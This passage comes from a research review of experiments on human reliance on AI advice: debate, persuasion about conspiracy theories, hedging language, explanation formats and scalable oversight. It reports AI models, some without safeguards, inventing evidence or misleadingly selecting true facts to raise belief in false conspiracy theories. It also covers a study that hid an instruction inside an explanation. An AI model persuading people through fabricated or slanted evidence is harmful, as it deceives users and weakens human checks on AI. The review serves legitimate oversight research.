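Judges yielded too often when the advisor disagreed with them. They switched to its answer in 133 of 223 sessions (60%), correcting 62 wrong answers but abandoning 71 right ones. That was three quarters of their wrong answers and about half of their right ones. Accuracy still fell because the judges had initially been right more often than wrong, so an advisor who disagreed was usually wrong.

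People switched far less often in the data Berger and colleagues pooled, but most of them had seen little more than a verdict. Rahman and colleagues' judges spent about 11 minutes on each claim and could question an advisor that cited evidence. A long, well-sourced argument seems to make people much less reluctant to change an answer, including a correct one.

Mainstream judges abandoned 60.5% of their right answers when the advisor argued against them, compared with 39.1% for sceptical judges. Chance would not easily produce a difference this large, though each judge contributed several sessions. The gap may exist because sceptics are more used to hearing people argue against their views, but the experiment did not test this.

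The paper's abstract reports that debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. These figures are the differences in final accuracy between debate and the single advisor. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The difference is larger for mainstream judges because the single advisor lowered their accuracy. For sceptics, the difference was not significant (p = 0.2).

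Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. The published percentages imply that judges corrected about 45% of their wrong first answers whether they heard a debate or a single advisor, but abandoned only 15% of their right ones after a debate, compared with 31% after a single advisor. Their confidence was also better calibrated after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 (lower is better). The single-advisor score is worse than the 0.25 that judges would have scored by giving every answer a 50% chance of being right.

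Whether debate works better than a single advisor depends on how often the advisor is right. Overall, judges ended up with the advisor's answer in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. At those rates, judges would have been as accurate as with debate if the advisor were right 70% of the time, and about 79% accurate if it were right 90% of the time. Debate therefore makes most sense when nobody knows how reliable the advisor is, or when people suspect it of arguing for whatever suits its developer.

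Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with language models. GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy with debate, and 78.5% when the researchers gave it the human judges' beliefs and backgrounds and told the debaters about them. GPT-4o was judging debates between copies of itself, so these results may not carry over to other judges.

### Arguing against conspiracy theories, and for them

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether arguments can move people against their prior views, because many psychologists have assumed that believers have little interest in evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 2,193 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had most of them discuss it with an AI that argued against it. Participants started out about 80% confident in their theory. After the standard conversation, confidence fell by 10.9 points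 in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted about something unrelated. In the second experiment, 23% of those who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it.

The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, nor did presenting the exchange as a debate or halving the length of the AI's replies. The effect weakened greatly only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, in which case confidence fell by just 3.8 points.

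Costello and colleagues pooled these results with two earlier experiments and found that the conversation reduced belief by about 2 points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Among people with low trust, the conversation still reduced belief by 10.7 points.

Arguments can also move people toward false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two shifts could be due to chance. A fact-check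 rated 91% of the theories false.

People gave the AI better ratings when it argued for the theory. They scored its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, against 3.84 for the AI that argued against. They also found it more collaborative and felt that they had learned more. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after arguments for the theory (0.52 points against 0.37 on a seven-point scale). The arguments that people rated as stronger were less accurate, with 26.5% of their factual claims false, compared with 11.8% on the other side. (One sentence in the paper, on all four experiments together, gives the higher ratings to the AI that argued against the theories. It contradicts the abstract and the discussion and is probably a slip.)

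Costello and colleagues suggest that people liked having their suspicions affirmed. This is plausible, but participants started at about 55 on a 100-point scale, so the AI barely agreed with them. An argument for a conspiracy theory may also seem more interesting because fewer people have heard it, and a model that can invent evidence can sound convincing more easily. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two sides did not make equally good arguments.

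In later experiments, when GPT-4o had to use only accurate claims, its arguments for the theories raised belief by 4.6 points, while its arguments against them lowered it by 11.0. The remaining effect came partly from true statements that the AI selected or presented misleadingly. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when instructed to argue for a theory, whereas GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0.

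The new beliefs were easy to reverse. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims left people 5.8 points less convinced than they were at the start. People were also more cautious about acting on their new beliefs. Arguments against a theory cut the share willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points, but arguments for it from Claude, Gemini and Grok raised that share by only 4 to 9 points.

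### Why people prefer agreement but still change their minds

People's ratings of an AI don't measure how much it changes their beliefs. Someone who shares a model's opinion may rate its arguments highly without changing their beliefs, because they already accept its conclusion. A model that disagrees with them may seem less competent but still offer a fact they had not considered. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed that even an unbiased reader should become less sure of both the AI and their own answer when the two disagree.

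The conspiracy experiments suggest that evidence matters more than liking or trust once a conversation has begun. But *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less if they think it is politically biased.

This evidence counts against the simplest version of the third view, in which people accept what matches their prior view and reject the rest. People do rate an AI higher when it agrees with them, but Rahman and colleagues' judges switched sides in most of their disagreements with a lone advisor, and committed believers in conspiracy theories moved by 10 points or more. The evidence fits the persuasion view better, since wrong arguments moved people nearly as far as right ones unless the AI had to stick to the truth.

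Trust may matter more when people choose an AI than during the conversation. These experiments assigned people an AI and asked them to talk to it, but outside the laboratory people choose which AI to use and when to stop. If they return to the one that agrees with them, they will seldom hear the arguments that could change their minds. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people more likely to say they would return, but did not observe whether they did.

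In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots took on a political identity and agreed or disagreed with the participant. Conversations that defied expectations, such as those in which a chatbot from the participant's own side disagreed, reduced polarization. They also left participants with less trust in AI than conversations in which a chatbot from their own side agreed.

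An AI can also lose trust by correctly disagreeing with a user. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes a participant who brought a mistaken theory about a machine-learning problem to a chatbot designed not to flatter. The chatbot corrected the theory, but the participant ignored its suggested fixes and later rated it as unreliable because it had disagreed.

### Keeping the argument the same

No experiment described here gave people on both sides of an opinion equally good arguments. Eder and colleagues' model generated its replies without a script, and agreeing was the easier task. Cheng and colleagues compared praise with criticism, which differ in more than their conclusions. The AI that promoted conspiracy theories made more false claims than the one that disputed them.

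Opinion questions allow a cleaner comparison, because the same facts can often support opposite conclusions. Suppose an AI writes that a yearly tax of £10,000 on each of the 50,000 richest households would raise £50 million. One version of the argument supports the tax because public services need the money, and the other opposes it because private investment needs the money. The correct figure is £500 million, so both versions contain the same mistake, which understates the benefit in one and the cost in the other. As in the earlier design for factual questions, researchers could give each supporter and opponent of the tax one version, pay them to find errors, and see whether they miss the mistake more often when they agree with the conclusion.

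Whether trust gained through agreement on a contested opinion carries over to other subjects needs a separate test. After a conversation about such an opinion, the same AI could answer factual questions on unrelated subjects, with a known mix of right and wrong answers. If agreement had earned unwarranted trust, people whose opinion the AI had shared would have a lower threshold for accepting its answers but would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Repeating the test over several weeks, and letting people choose between an AI that agrees with everyone and one that sometimes objects, would show whether they learn to discount agreement they could have had for any opinion.

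## Whether length, wording and format change acceptance

*Style* means the length of an explanation, how certain it sounds, the voice that delivers it and the layout of its reasoning, all of which can change while the answer and the reasons for it stay the same.

If an AI uses the same confident tone for every answer, the tone can make all its answers more convincing but can't help readers tell which are right. A change of style should therefore mostly shift readers' threshold for accepting answers. But a clearer layout may help readers find mistakes, and if an AI sounds hesitant mainly when it is likely to be wrong, its tone is evidence of whether an answer is right.

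Few experiments change an explanation's style without also changing its content. A language model prompted to write a longer explanation usually adds reasons, and one prompted to sound unsure may add grounds for doubt. Many of the effects below are therefore partly due to content.

### Longer explanations

The main evidence on length comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues. Their 301 participants each read 40 answers from an older language model (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini) and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers took the questions from academic multiple-choice tests and a trivia collection, and chose ones on which the models' own confidence ranged from low to high, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time.

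The first 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, they would have rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 59 or 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its answer, would have picked the right one 75 to 78% of the time. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, that is a discrimination of 0.3 to 0.4 for people and about 1 for the models. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

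The other 179 people saw answers in nine styles, combining three lengths with three levels of certainty. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third length was a single sentence of about nine words that gave no reasons, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

People were more confident in an answer with a one-sentence explanation than in one with no explanation, and more confident still when the explanation was long. They did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They would have ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with one-sentence explanations, and the data favour no difference by about four to one.

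The persuasion view predicts this, but the effect isn't due to length alone. A short explanation adds a reason that the single sentence lacks, and a long one probably adds more reasons. To isolate length, researchers would have to pad the short explanation with restatements.

The participants also knew too little to use the extra reasons. On the multiple-choice questions, where they gave their own answers, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Longer explanations might help readers who can check them, but this experiment had few such readers.

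### Sounding sure or unsure

Wording had a strong effect in the same experiment. People were least confident in an answer when the model wrote that it was "not sure", more confident when it was "somewhat sure", and most confident when it was "sure". This held for all three models and both kinds of question.

Here too, the content sometimes changed with the wording. When GPT-3.5 was told to sound unsure about its correct answer to a question about two carts that collide and stick together, its response included the possibility that the carts were not moving in the same direction. Only the nine-word versions differed solely in how much certainty they expressed.

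*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) also found that an answer's opening phrase affected how often people relied on it. They relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 88% of those beginning "I'm sure it's". The order was less clear for phrases in between, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the order of neighbouring phrases means little.

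*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, with or without seeing responses from a fictional AI search engine. People who saw expressions of uncertainty overrelied on the AI less and answered more accurately, particularly when the uncertainty was in the first person. Microsoft's guidance for designers, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, soon took up the finding. It recommends first-person phrases of this kind, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them with their own users.

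A gain in accuracy does not show that people got better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. If hedging makes people accept fewer answers, right or wrong, it raises accuracy when the AI is less accurate than its readers would be alone and lowers it when the AI is more accurate. This is the formula from Bansal and colleagues' case in reverse. Hedging phrases that helped people with a weak model in 2024 could therefore reduce accuracy if a much better model attached them to every answer.

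The result changes if the wording depends on how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose an AI has high internal confidence in half of its answers, which are right 90% of the time, and low confidence in the other half, which are right 50% of the time. Suppose also that readers who know nothing about the subject accept 80% of answers that begin "I'm sure" and 40% of those that begin "I'm not sure".

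| How the AI chooses its wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "I'm sure" | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| At random | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| By its internal confidence | 66% | 47% | 0.49 |

Readers accept 60% of answers in both of the last two rows. In the last row, they are better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, even without examining any reasons, because the wording now conveys the model's information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Cohen and colleagues gave people similar information as numerical probabilities.

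Steyvers and colleagues tested this idea by simulation. They used two cut-offs to divide the model's internal confidence into "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", and kept only the judgements where the wording the participant had seen matched the model's confidence. In all three versions of the experiment, people's confidence in this subset was closer to the models' real accuracy than with ordinary explanations, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

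Nobody in the experiment read a series of answers with matched wording. Readers who did might learn that hesitant answers are often wrong and respond to them more strongly, or get used to the phrases and stop noticing them. Matched wording also didn't make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions any more or less accurate. They could better tell which of the AI's answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace them.

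### Five formats for the same answer

Palod and colleagues, whose exam-problem experiment supplied an earlier example of how measures can disagree, compared five formats. Each had 25 readers, who earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The formats were:

- the answer alone
- the raw reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, the model that had solved the problem
- a summary of that trace by a second model, in under 250 words
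- a one-sided explanation, in which a third model argued that the answer was right
- a two-sided explanation, in which the third model argued for and against the answer in up to 250 words each

The percentages below are from Palod and colleagues, and d′ (discrimination) and c (the acceptance threshold) are calculated from them. The last column gives the share of judgements in which people said the text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

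| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 56.5% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 72.4% |

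(The figures for recall and accuracy elsewhere in the paper imply that trace readers accepted about 55% of wrong answers, with a discrimination of 0.58. The difference is too small to matter.)

In the earlier comparison, traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as two-sided explanations did. Trace readers accepted about 15 percentage points more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues credit only the two-sided format with an improvement, reasoning that only it raised acceptance of right answers while clearly lowering acceptance of wrong ones. But people can get better at telling the two apart even if they accept more of both, as long as acceptance of right answers rises more.

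The paper's significance tests don't support the claim either. In its regression, two-sided explanations led to more accurate judgements than the answer alone (p = 0.032), but accuracy did not differ significantly between two-sided explanations and traces (p = 0.933). The regression compared every format with the two-sided one, so it didn't test traces against the answer alone. Because accuracy was the same with traces as with two-sided explanations, traces would presumably also have led to significantly more accurate judgements than the answer alone.

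Even the p-value of 0.032 looks too low. In a simpler comparison in the same appendix, two-sided explanations had an advantage of 7.3 percentage points over the answer alone (95% interval −2.6 to 17.0), and an ordinary test of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.15.

The difference in threshold between traces and two-sided explanations is also uncertain (0.20, with a standard error of about 0.13). In the paper's own tests, the two groups did not differ significantly in accepting wrong answers (p = 0.139) or right ones (p = 0.072). The contrast is clearest between one-sided and two-sided explanations, with people having higher odds of accepting wrong answers when the explanation was one-sided (p = 0.017), although another interval in the appendix is consistent with no difference.

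The paper's example of a two-sided explanation suggests why this format might change readers' threshold for accepting an answer. The AI has solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer is that someone could have misapplied the symmetry rule or slipped while integrating by parts. It doesn't identify either mistake in the solution. Such doubts apply to almost any answer, so they would make readers warier without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. An objection that pointed to a real error would be much more useful. Two-sided explanations also add arguments that the other formats lack, so they differ in content as well as style.

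Before seeing each answer, people said whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out, or could not. Palod and colleagues conclude that two-sided explanations help most when people are unsure of their ability. This held for problems people thought they might solve, where accuracy was 64.0% with two-sided explanations and 61.7% with traces. On problems they said they could not solve, traces did slightly better (58.9% against 56.7%). When people said they knew the solution, accuracy was 61.5% with two-sided explanations and 80.0% with the answer alone. Reading arguments against an answer may have led some of them to abandon what they knew, but these groups are very small (8 correct judgements out of 13 would give 61.5%).

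The same format could also affect readers very differently. When readers called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and correctly judged whether it was right 55.8% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, those figures were 35.6% and 66.7%. Readers rated helpfulness after deciding whether the answer was right, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

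### Chains, plans and subproblems

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 write reasoning traces in six layouts for arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles. They kept 27 problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six layouts, and inserted a single error into some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited through university classes each read one problem in all six layouts and marked the step they thought was wrong, if any.

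| Layout | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step chain | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Chain chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer layouts with more structure but are better at checking a plain chain of reasoning. They emphasize false alarms, where people saw an error in correct reasoning. If readers reacted to whole answers in the same way, the more structured layouts would lead to underreliance, whereas the usual worry is that polished explanations lead to overreliance.

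The evidence on false alarms is limited. Each person judged each layout once in this task, and some of those solutions contained errors, so each false-alarm rate comes from fewer than 50 judgements. The percentages match 2 false alarms in 26 for the plain chain and 5 in 24 for subproblems, a difference of three people. Preferences were also close, with 13 people choosing the plan and 11 each choosing the plain chain and the subproblems.

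The difference in locating errors is larger. Readers found 95.5% of errors in plain chains and 57.1% in plans, a gap that chance would rarely produce in groups of this size. But the layouts did not contain the same errors. For the factual questions, the researchers inserted errors into only two of the six layouts, and errors are easier to see in some places than in others. Each layout also came from a different prompt, so the solutions differed in length and detail.

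The study asked people how far they would rely on the reasoning, but not whether they would accept or reject the final answers. By this measure, people trusted the plain chain most (4.04 out of 5), just ahead of the plan (3.88), and it was also the layout they checked best.

### Text, charts and highlighting

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which students would drop out, with help from an AI. All 283 people in the analysis made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. Three groups then saw how much each fact about the student had counted in the AI's prediction, either as highlighting in the student's record, as a bar chart or as a written description. A fourth group saw no explanation. The task was the same as in the team's other experiment, and two of the four groups seem to come from that experiment.

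When the AI disagreed with people who had no previous experience of AI, those who read a text explanation had 6.5 times the odds of switching to its answer compared with those who got no explanation. For those who saw a bar chart, the odds were 4.9 times as high. Highlighting had no clear effect. Both ratios are very imprecise (the 95% interval for text runs from 2 to 22). Among people with experience of AI, the ratio for text was about 1.8.

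The text explanations did little to help inexperienced readers tell right advice from wrong. They switched to right advice 76.7% of the time and to wrong advice 73.3% of the time, compared with 51.1% and 36.9% for experienced readers of the same text. The researchers present this breakdown as descriptive only, because each person saw few wrong predictions.

A design flaw makes it hard to attribute the effect to format. The text and bar-chart groups took part in a second round, with a different AI. In the first round, the researchers had scripted the predictions and worked backwards from them to the explanations. In the second, they used a real model, weakened to match the scripted AI's accuracy. People may have switched more in the second round because the predictions or explanations were more convincing, regardless of format.

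The second round did show that people paid little attention to the explanations' content. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the answer that went against the data. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In that case, the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them. Readers who skim an explanation can react to its appearance but not to flaws in its reasoning.

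### Rhetoric and voice

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can get its facts right and still do harm through its wording. In the study, 162 people who reported medical training answered questions from the US medical licensing exam before and after reading an AI's analysis. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in about 3% of cases people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In 19 of those cases the AI's answer had been right, so something other than its conclusion must have changed their minds.

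Wording is only one possible explanation for why people changed their answers. The experiment did not give people the same facts in different words, and participants explained their changes after learning the correct answer, when they had a reason to blame the AI. One participant rightly thought that a patient's earwax needed no treatment, then changed their mind after reading that it might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng, Chan and colleagues attribute this to language that emphasizes a loss, but the analysis also raised a new medical possibility.

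To hold the facts constant, the researchers had one language model play both a rational reader and a reader with human biases. The two readers' decisions differed on 1.1% of questions when GPT-5.1 had written the analysis and on 14.6% when a small Llama model had. Because the researchers told the second reader to be biased, these rates don't show how often the same wording would mislead a person.

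*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of style because it kept the recommendations the same and changed only the voice. Its 81 participants read eight descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each, listened to an AI's recommendation with a short reason, and chose again. Half the recommendations came in a human-like voice with audible breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat synthetic one. Within each voice, half confirmed the person's first choice and half contradicted it.

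People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it confirmed their choice. Whether the AI's voice sounded human-like made no significant difference to how often they changed their diagnosis, how confident they were or how long they took. Yet they rated the human-like voice as more trustworthy, another case where stated trust did not match reliance.

The study had only about 160 contradicted choices for each voice, so it could have missed a difference of 10 percentage points in switching. Hesitations in the human-like voice may also have weakened its effect by making it sound unsure. The researchers, who are not doctors, did not judge which diagnoses were correct, so they could not test whether either voice made people better at rejecting bad advice.

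Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also see confirmation bias in the results, because confidence rose by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale after agreement but fell by only 0.09 after disagreement. The 0.09 drop combines people who kept their diagnosis, whose confidence fell by 0.36, with people who switched and were rating a different diagnosis. An unbiased person who switched to a more convincing answer would have no reason to report less confidence.

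### How secure the effects are

The effect of expressed certainty is the best established. Three separate projects from 2024 found it using different questions, and in two of them the differences were very large. Participants in all three mostly had little information besides the AI's text. The claim that matching the wording to the model's confidence improves discrimination has much weaker support, since it comes from re-sorting one dataset.

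The evidence on length also comes from a single paper, although it pools three versions of the experiment with different models and questions. Longer explanations with more reasons probably make non-experts more confident, but no one has tested whether extra words without extra reasons would do the same.

Each claim about a particular format rests on one small study. Palod and colleagues had 25 people per format, but would need more than 300 to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 in discrimination between two formats with eight answers each. Lim and colleagues' finding about false alarms needs to be repeated with the same errors in every layout, and Spillner and colleagues' finding about text with the same AI in every group.

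## Which forms of help bring acceptance closer to accuracy

Besides rewording an AI's answers, designers can try to help people rely on it more appropriately by making them think before they see an answer, presenting arguments against the answer, warning about the AI's limits or showing how sure it is. Such help is useful if it lowers acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. Links to sources did this in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and debate kept Rahman and colleagues' judges from abandoning right answers. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations did no better than a reasoning trace.

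This test is a little too easy to pass when people accept nearly everything. Suppose a reader accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, then becomes warier without getting any better at telling them apart (d′ stays at 1.12). Acceptance could then fall by only 8 points for right answers, to 87%, but by 19 points for wrong ones, to 51%.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argued in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom study each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. They made one of the first attempts to reduce overreliance by changing how people receive the AI's advice, using designs that force people to think, which they called *cognitive forcing functions*. The idea came from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements.

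The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient.

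| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people using them still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the benefit can't be credited specifically to asking people for their own answer first. Spillner and colleagues later found that asking first made people accept more wrong predictions.

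Buçinca and colleagues report that the forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, these people improved more at choosing the best replacement (from 2% to 11%) than others did (from 3% to 6%), but both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient (21 and 17 points). People also tended to do better on the AI's wrong suggestions when they trusted and liked the system less, so a designer who relied on satisfaction ratings might discard the more protective design.

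### Why the gain can vanish

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, yet the overall score rose by only one point. The published figures imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. A small loss on three quarters of the meals cancelled most of a large gain on the rest:

change in score = (0.25 × 19) − (0.75 × 5) = 1 point

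If an AI is right 75% of the time, each point people lose on its right answers cancels three points gained on its wrong ones, and if it is right 95% of the time, each point lost cancels 19. If people had responded the same way to the more accurate AI, the forcing designs would have lowered their score by about 4 points. The designs would then be worthwhile only if a mistake on one of the AI's wrong answers did at least five times as much harm as a mistake on one of its right answers.

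A real gain can also be too small to detect. If help raises people's accuracy by 16 points when the AI is wrong and doesn't change it when the AI is right, overall accuracy rises by 4 points with an AI that is right 75% of the time, and by less than 1 point with one that is right 95% of the time. An experiment needs about 2,000 judgements in each group to have a good chance of detecting even the 4-point gain.

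### Reminders, highlighting and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other ways of making people more careful. The 400 participants answered two hard law-school questions and guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone first, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. About half the advice was bad.

A control group saw the advice with an explanation. A second group saw the same text followed by a reminder to verify it. A third group saw highlights on the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out what the AI was recommending.

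On the law-school questions, highlighting and hiding the answer both made people better at resisting wrong advice. They also seem to have made people follow right advice less, although this effect was not significant. Only the reminder made people better at both resisting wrong advice and following right advice. On the jar task, none of the three improved appropriate reliance. Hiding the answer made people take significantly longer on both tasks.

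Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. This ratio can rise simply because people become more cautious about all advice. If the two rates fall from 60% and 40% to 50% and 30%, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.67, even though discrimination stays at about 0.5. Most of the interventions did not show an improvement even on this lenient measure.

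The evidence that the reminder helped is also weak. Its improvement was the only significant one in 12 comparisons of this ratio, and it depends on two questions. The reminder was the same for every answer, so people could not use it to identify which advice was wrong. It could only have helped by prompting them to check, and the researchers acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every time.

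Better help could have raised accuracy further. Accuracy on the law-school questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1% after people saw the AI's advice, but it would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

### Arguments for both answers

People can judge more accurately with help than without it and still do worse than if they had accepted everything the model said. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Confirmation bias*, which reports two studies of *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to let people check AI systems that know more than they do.

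In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, chatted freely with a language model, and then gave their probabilities again. (The paper names the model as GPT-3.5 in some places and GPT-4 in others.) The researchers had asked the model each question directly beforehand, and chose the questions so that it had answered three of each person's four correctly. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, and forbade them to look anything up. Before the chat, half the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

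People were right 55% of the time at first. After the chat, accuracy rose to 73% among those who had read the arguments and 69% among those who had not. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers, and the group without arguments did significantly worse than that (p = 0.003).

The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. However, people who had read them were more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong (p < 0.001), and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when it was right. If the 4-point overall difference between the groups came entirely from questions the model got wrong, the difference on those questions would be 16 points. Each group gave only 384 final answers, so the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, and the study was too small to rule out a useful overall gain. The result for wrong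 answers needs repeating, because the researchers had not planned that analysis and each person saw only one question the model got wrong.

Reading both arguments made people generally less willing to move towards the model's answer, and this caution was not significantly stronger when the answer was wrong. Because the model was usually right, their probability estimates were less accurate, with a Brier score about 14% worse than the other group's.

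Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat and argued for it. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies, worked out the answer from its replies to different questions, or both. Offering some participants a bonus for a good questioning strategy made no significant difference.

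### An earlier success

These results were less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that people chatting with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed that experiment and found that, on its factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model fewer messages than those who ended up with a wrong one (4.5 against 5.6 on average). The difference was larger in a repeat experiment (3.6 against 5.8). On questions about a long text, the number of messages made no clear difference.

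They suggest that people answered the factual questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This could produce a better score than the person or the model could get alone, without anyone becoming good at spotting the model's errors. The advantage would shrink as models came to know everything their users know. The explanation is plausible, but the number of messages is weak evidence for it, because people may have sent more messages about harder questions, which they were also more likely to get wrong.

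### Twenty minutes of research

The second study gave people much more time and let them use the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on much the same subjects. For each question, people gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and step-by-step argument, gave a second probability, researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a final one. Half the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 to look into. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

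The suggested questions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. When GPT-4 was wrong, both groups moved towards its answer equally. When it was right, the group with suggested questions moved towards its answer less. Legal, medical and language experts reviewed the suggested questions for the problems GPT-4 got wrong and thought only about 40% would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

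In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened among the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The researchers attribute the increase to confirmation bias. Someone who checks a few claims in a faulty argument and finds them true may come to trust the conclusion, as could happen with the Olympic answer.

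Bias is one possible explanation, but the questions themselves may also be to blame. The easily available evidence on some of them may point the wrong way, which would mislead an unbiased researcher as well as GPT-4. Another ten people, who used the internet but no AI, were right 73% of the time. If they did well on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, its answers probably misled the others; if they did badly, the questions were probably the problem. However, the paper reports only their overall accuracy.

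Those ten people's scores varied far more than the scores of people who saw GPT-4's answers, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points against 4 to 6 in the two main groups. Two of the ten scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58.3%. This suggests that seeing GPT-4's answers moved both strong and weak researchers towards GPT-4's own level of accuracy.

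Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which extra help had worked better than just showing people a leading model's preferred answer and its argument. The debates tested by Rahman and colleagues outperformed only an advisor that did not choose which side to argue.

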